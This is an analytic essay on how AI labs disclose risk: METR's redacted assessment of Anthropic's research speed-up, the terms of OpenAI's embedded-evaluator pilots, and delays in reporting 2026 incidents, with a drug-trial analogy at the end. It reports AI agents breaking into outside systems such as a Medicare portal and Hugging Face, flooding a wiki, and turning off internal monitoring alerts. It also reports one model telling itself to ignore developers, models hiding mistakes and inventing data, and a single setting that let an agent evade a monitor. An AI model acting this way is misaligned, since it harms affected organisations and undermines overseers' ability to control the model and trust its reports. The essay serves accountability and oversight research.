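Still, METR's central figures do not clearly contradict Anthropic's public sentence. Anthropic was comparing research with and without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If progress has doubled, and would have been 1.2 times the old rate without the added help from AI, then that help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The full effect of AI is somewhat larger, because employees already used some AI in the earlier period. Both statements could therefore be true, but a reader who took "not yet twice as fast" to mean that progress had not doubled would have been wrong by October.

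The choice of comparison matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to acceleration. Redwood Research described the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of progress. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automating AI research, so the company had revised its test since February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the November assessment. In it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

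METR had far more information than the public, but it could say only that Anthropic's claims were "plausible". Its range for October was 1.3 to 3, so a company with the same uncertainty could defend placing itself above or below a threshold of two. A rule could prevent this by requiring extra safeguards unless the company showed that it was below the threshold, although a cautious threshold would sometimes trigger safeguards too early.

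### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The company was entitled to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

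Anthropic allowed METR to publish the index results, including points for the unreleased models, but removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can examine the basis for the 1.9 far more closely than that for the claim that nothing is likely to slow progress soon. According to KSL, the redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. thezvi thought METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the public one. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

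METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal for such important questions. Because of the assessment, readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic's account alone, but they cannot check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right decision but was still weighing the costs and benefits. He said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

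His argument is strong for technical methods that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for evidence on how much AI helps or whether progress might slow down, unless that evidence would also reveal the methods. Only people who have seen the full report can judge how much of the missing material is of each kind. With its share sale approaching, Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, whether or not secrecy made the world safer.

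Neither of McCandlish's reasons prevents a government from reading the full report in confidence. thezvi proposed that Congress obtain it, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then judge the evidence on bottlenecks without giving competitors a guide, provided they had the expertise to interpret material that left METR uncertain.

McCandlish promised the report "in the coming weeks", along with new safety and security measures. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes the company's voluntary steps towards them. The promised report has a narrower purpose: to state how fast Anthropic's models are improving and where the company stands relative to its own policy.

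## The terms on which outsiders are let in

Anthropic could remove so much of METR's November report because the terms of the assessment allowed it. Assessors need a lab's permission to work inside it, and the lab can attach conditions. Even with outside assessment, the company may therefore still control what the public learns, through its contract with the assessor.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", and Altman pledged to give them the same level of access as employees. But in October Reuters reported that, in private negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5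 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Reuters had also seen a contract with a clause that labs already use with some evaluators. The clause can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies typically ask this of the firms they work with. But nearly everything worth reporting from inside a lab is confidential, so the clause could let the company block publication of most of an assessor's evidence, and perhaps the findings too.

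Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

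Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Anthropic's exception for new firms could apply to its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it could block the first reports from the programme that Amodei promised. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

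Amodei's promise also had limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that he would let a developer redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information, as well as other parties' secrets. He would not let it redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

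| Assessor | Subject | Announced arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, with a separate assessment of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
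| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat.

A contract can reduce selective disclosure if it sets out, before anyone knows the results, what the assessor may see and publish. If it leaves those decisions until later, the company can make them after seeing the results. OpenAI's agreements contain both kinds of terms.

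### Choosing and paying the assessor

The seven design questions that Charnock and colleagues work through do not include who chooses the assessor. At present, the lab chooses. A company worried about its monitoring could invite a group that knows little about monitoring, and would then not need to redact anything. OpenAI does not seem to have done this. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors "four good picks" while criticising the terms they had accepted.

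OpenAI also approves individual team members in many cases. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected to this. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit Transluce, says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. There are precedents for such a check. For example, states must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites. But a company could also use it to keep out a researcher with a record of finding embarrassing faults, and the public would probably never know.

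Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR does not accept payment for its assessments either, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that METR has acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An assessor that refuses a fee is still not independent if the company can decline to invite it back.

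Faculty's position is more awkward because its parent, Accenture, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. Charnock and colleagues say assessors should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, as well as payments that depend on the findings. Accenture's partnership looks like a significant tie, unless the companies can show it is too small to matter.

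Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of independence. Even so, thezvi thought Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looked like contract work, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. That work is useful, but it gives the public little basis for judging OpenAI.

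### Scope, access and time

A company can keep a whole subject out of a report without redacting anything, by narrowing the scope. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". OpenAI selected its largest run for review. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it will not see the worst behaviour if that occurred in another run. The choice is still better than it might have been, because the largest run is an obvious place to look and, as far as anyone can tell, OpenAI did not pick it for its good results.

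thezvi's main complaint was that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Among the examples was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on alignment, with some attention to monitoring. None is mainly about security controls, although OpenAI's agents had escaped theirs in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

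Within the agreed scope, the company decides what assessors can examine, which affects the flaws they can find. In March 2026, in the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its agents. Those systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR said that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to notice this. If Anthropic had offered only documents, it could have unknowingly kept the flaw hidden.

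Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited written reasoning and many transcripts of past tests. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree, and may by then know what Transluce has begun to find. Transluce will, however, publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

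OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible. It agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise will be hard to enforce. One of Reuters' sources said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. If a document is both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, a company can withhold it and truthfully cite its commercial sensitivity.

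A deadline can also keep evidence out of a report. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under a strict two-day limit, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set. Assessors who test models before release often have less room to negotiate. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days but got four, so it reduced the scope of its work. The disclosure standard it follows, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

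Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, partly because a lab's systems change so quickly that findings soon go out of date. They also warn that a company that chooses when it is assessed may prefer times when it expects good results. Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing access". OpenAI's first agreements are pilots, and the announced periods are four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce.

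### Talking to staff

Employees can tell assessors about problems that nobody wrote down. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

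When a company chooses which employees an assessor interviews, it can greatly affect what the assessor learns, even if nobody lies. Suppose 40 people work on a monitoring system, four of them know of a serious failure, and all four would mention it if asked. An assessor who interviews ten people at random has about a 70% chance of meeting at least one of the four. A company that chooses the ten can reduce that chance to zero, either deliberately or by picking senior managers who have not heard about the failure.

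Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also keeps an employee's account of a skipped test out of the report if OpenAI declines to confirm it and no record exists. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable, but readers would still not learn about the skipped test.

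thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could also make other employees reluctant to talk. All three researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and no colleague he asked had a good answer for why they were negotiating at all after a public promise.

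### Review and redaction

A public account of an assessment can range from a bare statement that it took place to a detailed report with evidence. METR and Redwood Research accepted terms near the less open end for their work on OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors could not disclose that it had done so.

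The November terms are better. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These explanations matter because readers can't allow for an omission they don't know about, which is also why silence is profitable in Dye's model.

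No such statement can make up for Transluce's agreement not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test themselves. Transluce will test at least one of these models, but the public will learn nothing specific about it.

Companies can influence a report without using any contractual right. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A clause about editorial control would not remove that worry, because the company could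 still refuse the next assessment.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings altogether. In their version, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers could then draw an unfavourable conclusion from the missing report, much as Grossman's buyers do from a missing label. Without that notice, a blocked assessment would look the same as one that never happened. Charnock and colleagues favour a guarantee that developers cannot block publication, along with detailed reports at least every three months.

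### Where a complaint can go

An assessor that finds something serious needs to reach someone who can act on it. Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI go first to a contact at the company. They can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, through which the OpenAI Foundation's board exercises independent oversight. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

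This makes it much harder for managers to hide a bad result from the people who oversee them. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the terms Transluce has announced do not include a way to report findings to the government. OpenAI can therefore keep a serious finding about an internal model within its own structure. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, but they think companies may resist this while participation is voluntary.

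### The case for limits

Labs have secrets worth protecting. An assessor who sits in a lab's office can overhear conversations about unrelated work and learn how its engineers solve problems, and redaction can't undo that. According to Reuters' sources, the companies feared such knowledge would reach rivals and were considering having employees watch the assessors and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another option is a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

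Because these measures restrict what assessors do with information, they can justify giving assessors more access. The drawback in a small field is that an expert who can work in only one lab at a time cannot directly compare two labs' practices, and voluntary disclosure already supports such comparisons poorly.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details from the public. A report that explained exactly how to avoid a monitor could help attackers until the company fixed the fault. But security does not justify hiding that the monitor failed, or how often it failed in tests.

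Outside assessment also carries a legal risk, because it creates records of a lab's failures that a court could order the lab to disclose. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A lab can avoid creating such records by refusing assessors. Charnock and colleagues think this could discourage well-intentioned companies from taking part or granting deep access. They nevertheless conclude that companies must largely accept the risk of embarrassing findings, because an assessment that cannot produce them provides no assurance. That seems right, although it is easier to ask this of a company that is legally required to take part.

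### Proposed remedies

The easiest remedy is to let assessors state whether a redaction was material, meaning that it affected their conclusions or readers' ability to judge those conclusions. The company can keep its secret, and readers learn how far to trust the remaining argument. This depends on the assessor's judgement, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back may be reluctant to call a redaction material.

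A columnist in Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper, suggested that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could cause harm. The report would still record the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for the redactions and any material disagreement. This would take the decision away from the lab, which has the most to lose from disclosure. But someone would have to appoint and pay the reviewer, and if the lab did both, it could still influence what was withheld. The reviewer would also need to understand the material well enough to judge whether a claimed danger is real, and few people outside the labs do.

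Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Common terms would help readers as well as assessors, because differences between two reports would then reflect the companies more than the contracts. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading labs signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, which leaves the labs free to ignore the letter.

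Until common terms exist, the right to describe the conditions of an assessment may be the most useful right an assessor can obtain. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the OpenAI pilot. Apollo may need it, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access could prevent the team from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo can at least tell the public which restrictions were responsible.

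## When companies reported the AI incidents of 2026

A company can withhold facts by reporting them late as well as by redacting them. In 2026, AI agents at several labs acted in ways their developers had not intended, sometimes on other organisations' computers. The table lists the main cases in rough date order. A dash means the date is unclear.

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Who spoke first |
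|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's six earlier cases | From October 2025 | — | — | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's breaches | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September | — | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Google's test | May | — | — | September | The press |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
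| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July, after detecting it itself | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta's case | — | — | — | By mid-September | Meta |
| Weakened monitoring inside OpenAI | 3 and 6 October | Same days | No outside party listed | 20 October | OpenAI |

In four of the eight cases, someone other than the lab disclosed the incident first. Google confirmed its incident only after a press report. Anthropic and Meta were the first to disclose theirs, but The Indian Express describes them as doing so months after the fact.

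The table also makes the labs look faster at reporting incidents than they are. It can include only incidents that have become public, and those with the longest reporting delays are the least likely to be public yet.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

The Medicare case has the fullest record, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events day by day. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September.

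Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, California time, to 10 September, Australian time. On either country's calendar alone, the gap is 83 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, a period that better monitoring would have shortened. At least 29 more passed afterwards, and only a willingness or a duty to report would have shortened that delay.

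According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the agent accessed no personal information, and a minister called what it did access "not particularly sensitive". But the portal stayed online until 15 September, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before the agency that could have closed the portal found out.

The government also lost time, because OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. The email waited almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, though OpenAI had offered one in its first email. The email of 10 September would satisfy a rule that only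 required labs to notify those affected, so it matters who receives the notice as well as when.

### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI reported its part in the Hugging Face intrusion much faster. Hugging Face first made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face had not determined which model powered the agents; OpenAI later identified it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, that it connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it announced its involvement the next day.

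A one-day delay between learning of an incident and disclosing it is hard to fault. However, a team inside OpenAI had noticed unauthorised behaviour by agents in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this behaviour was.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company "knows" something depends on whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers count, a company will appear to report promptly even when bad news is slow to reach them. Regulators could avoid this by also asking for the date an employee first noticed the behaviour.

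### Security incident or misalignment

OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until outsiders had found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when it had learned of the episode.

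OpenAI had an established procedure for security incidents, but it classed the episode as misalignment. It said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web accepted the distinction but noted that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which made the claim about standards too sweeping.

The company also said the behaviour resembled cases it had already reported. A second example gives regulators evidence that the problem has recurred, even if researchers learn little from it. Reporting it could also prompt the operators of other neglected websites to check for similar posts.

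The distinction between security incidents and misalignment soon became harder to maintain. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*, OpenAI said on 25 September that it had first seen the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, but had since concluded that the intrusion was driven by misaligned attempts to solve hard tasks.

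### The September framework

OpenAI's framework of 16 September created a separate procedure for reporting misalignment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases OpenAI published with the framework. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. In another, models in training tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data. The remaining reports concerned a model that looked for leaked credentials, models that put files on public websites without permission, and the message board in OpenAI's software repository.

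Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Taken literally, this definition covers a huge number of trivial errors. OpenAI does not promise to publish them all, so what the public learns depends mostly on how the company selects cases.

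Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership. No outsider takes part in the decision. Once the teams accept a case, they put it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
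| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and often involves third parties | No fixed limit, but an initial notice as soon as possible |

The fixed targets therefore apply to the simpler cases, while cases that affect other organisations usually have none. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach probably belonged there too. Tom's Hardware suggests this is why the six reports omitted it, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before publishing them. If OpenAI had applied its 12-day target to notifying the agency, counting from 12 August, the agency would have known by 28 August.

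The framework did work in a later case. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents interfered with an internal monitoring system on 3 and 6 October, and that the company detected each event the day it happened and published an account on 20 October. This met the 12-day target, if the period is counted from detection. OpenAI published the account before it understood the cause. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company said it still had no satisfying explanation.

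Publishing a timetable also helped people outside the company. On 18 September, an employee in an Australian minister's office read about the six- and 12-day targets and asked whether they applied to the Medicare breach, which the government had not yet announced. Officials could use the targets to estimate when OpenAI might disclose the breach publicly and to ask the company a specific question.

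### What the six reports are drawn from

The six reports are not a count of incidents, because one covered 27 affected summaries and another covered uploads in both October and January. OpenAI called the six an initial set and said they did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers.

Their dates are also unclear. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but the oldest case took place eleven months earlier. If "observed" means "noticed", that case went unnoticed for more than four months; otherwise, the description is wrong.

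A larger total appeared within days. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations by 26 September, including four Australian government bodies. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* adds that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected its review to take months. The six reports cannot be treated as a share of this total, because several describe behaviour that stayed inside OpenAI, which would not lead to a notice, and a single incident could lead to notices to several organisations.

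OpenAI could supply a more useful denominator, without naming anyone, by publishing how many cases employees had flagged, how many it had declined to disclose, how many were on each track, and how long the oldest pending case had been waiting. Outsiders could then notice if serious cases were accumulating on the slow track.

Even complete figures from one lab would not support a comparison with labs that look less carefully for incidents or disclose less about them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathered 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more of what it saw, so these counts do not show that its models misbehave seven times as often. METR warned that companies might have failed to report, or even to catch, much more severe incidents.

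### How delay changes the picture

If a company eventually publishes every incident but takes longer to publish the worst ones, readers who judge its models by the published incidents will meanwhile think them safer than they are. Suppose a lab has ten simple incidents and two serious ones every month, and publishes the simple ones after half a month and the serious ones after six months. Six months after the lab's first incidents, the public has seen 55 of the 60 simple ones and none of the 12 serious ones. After a year, it has seen 115 of 120 simple incidents but only 12 of 24 serious ones.

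Companies can also report a model's successes sooner than its problems. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI announced that result about two months before it reported that the model had behaved in unwanted ways during internal use. The gap would be selective disclosure if OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it announced the result, but unavoidable if it noticed the behaviour only later. Readers could tell which was true if OpenAI published the date it first saw the behaviour.

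### Legitimate reasons to wait

Investigating billions of agent runs takes time, and a hasty report can be wrong. Publishing details of a weakness before anyone has repaired it can also help attackers. For such reasons, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers weaknesses the company finds in other organisations' software, sets no strict timetable for publication. OpenAI may publish in several cases, including when the software's maker agrees to publication or fails to act, when attackers are already using the weakness, or when the law requires disclosure.

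These reasons justify delay in telling the public much better than delay in telling those affected. Only Services Australia could repair its portal, so the need for repair was a reason to contact the agency sooner. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August while it continued its investigation.

Sometimes the affected organisation wants secrecy. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. OpenAI therefore cannot be blamed for all of the 14 days between its email and the prime minister's announcement. The portal was offline by 15 September, so a short further delay did not leave it exposed. OpenAI generally withholds the names of organisations it has notified when this is necessary to protect them, but they are free to identify themselves. This is reasonable, but it means the public may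 never learn which services an agent affected.

Early notice of an incident is most useful if the evidence behind it survives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers should include in incident reports and what they should keep for investigators who ask. The written reasoning that some models produce while they work can help investigators identify a cause. OpenAI could find a June breach in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did, and a lab that deleted such records quickly would detect and report fewer incidents.

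### What the disclosures led to

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and restricted internet access during research. It also used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning and began the wider review that uncovered the Medicare breach. Without Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI might still have discovered its agents' role through the alert of 19 July, but would have faced less pressure to explain it.

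The reports also let outsiders argue about causes. Many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, accepted part of this criticism. He told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls and that its models had also advanced faster than it expected.

Australia's government responded most directly. It moved the portal's data to more secure systems and set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related incidents. The findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027. The government also began a forensic investigation and an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In the United States, official action is harder to connect to a particular disclosure. Scripps News linked California's executive order and the proposed ban on superintelligence to a broader debate, which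 included a public resignation at Anthropic and calls for a slowdown.

The Australian inquiry will also ask why the country's security agencies had not detected the breach before OpenAI revealed it. They found out because the company told them, and the company now faces possible prosecution. Other labs may draw an unwelcome lesson from this. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a lab R, that being caught hiding it costs H, and that the chance of being caught is q. A lab that cares only about its own costs will report if

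R < q × H

If being caught harms a company twice as much as reporting, it can expect less harm from staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. That chance looks low for a breach that a government's own agencies missed for 83 days, but higher for thousands of posts on a public wiki. Governments can make reporting less harmful by protecting those who report, as confidential schemes for pilots do, or make being caught more harmful by penalizing companies that miss a statutory deadline. Outside researchers such as the Nightingale Collective make discovery more likely, but only for incidents that leave traces they can access.

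## Drug trials and the registration of studies

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the misalignment cases flagged by its employees the company has published. Doctors had a similar problem for decades, because they could read the drug trials published in journals but could not count the ones that were never published. Researchers then obtained a much fuller record of trials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and compared it with the journals.

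Studies with favourable results are published more often than others, a tendency called publication bias. The main remedy is advance registration, in which researchers enter a trial in a public database before it starts and state what they will measure.

### How a useless drug can look effective

In a typical trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Researchers call the result positive if the patients on the drug do better on the main outcome by a statistically significant margin, one that chance alone would rarely produce. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing will still have a positive result in 2.5% of trials.

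A sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, can improve those odds. Suppose that each trial measures ten outcomes and that these are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them favours the useless drug is

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%

and with five such trials it is 1 − 0.975^50 ≈ 72%. The sponsor can leave four trials in a drawer, publish the fifth, and present the successful outcome as the one the trial set out to test. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers these percentages, but readers still think they are looking at one test when there were 50. As with the best of several benchmark scores, every number in the article can be correct.

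### The trials in the FDA's files

Neither method works well on the FDA. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians use it to check the results.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked the journals against the FDA's reviews of 74 trials. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under freedom of information law. They searched the journals for each trial and asked the manufacturers about any they could not find.

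| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agrees | Journal article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The 74 included 23 trials (31%) that were never published.

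Knowing how many trials were run would have corrected only part of the error. A doctor who knew that 74 trials existed, and assumed that all the missing ones had failed, would have put the positive share at 48 of 74, or 65%. Most of the remaining gap comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as successful. Nine of them omitted the result for the planned main outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a better result for another outcome. To detect this, a reader needs to know what the researchers had planned to measure as well as how many trials they ran.

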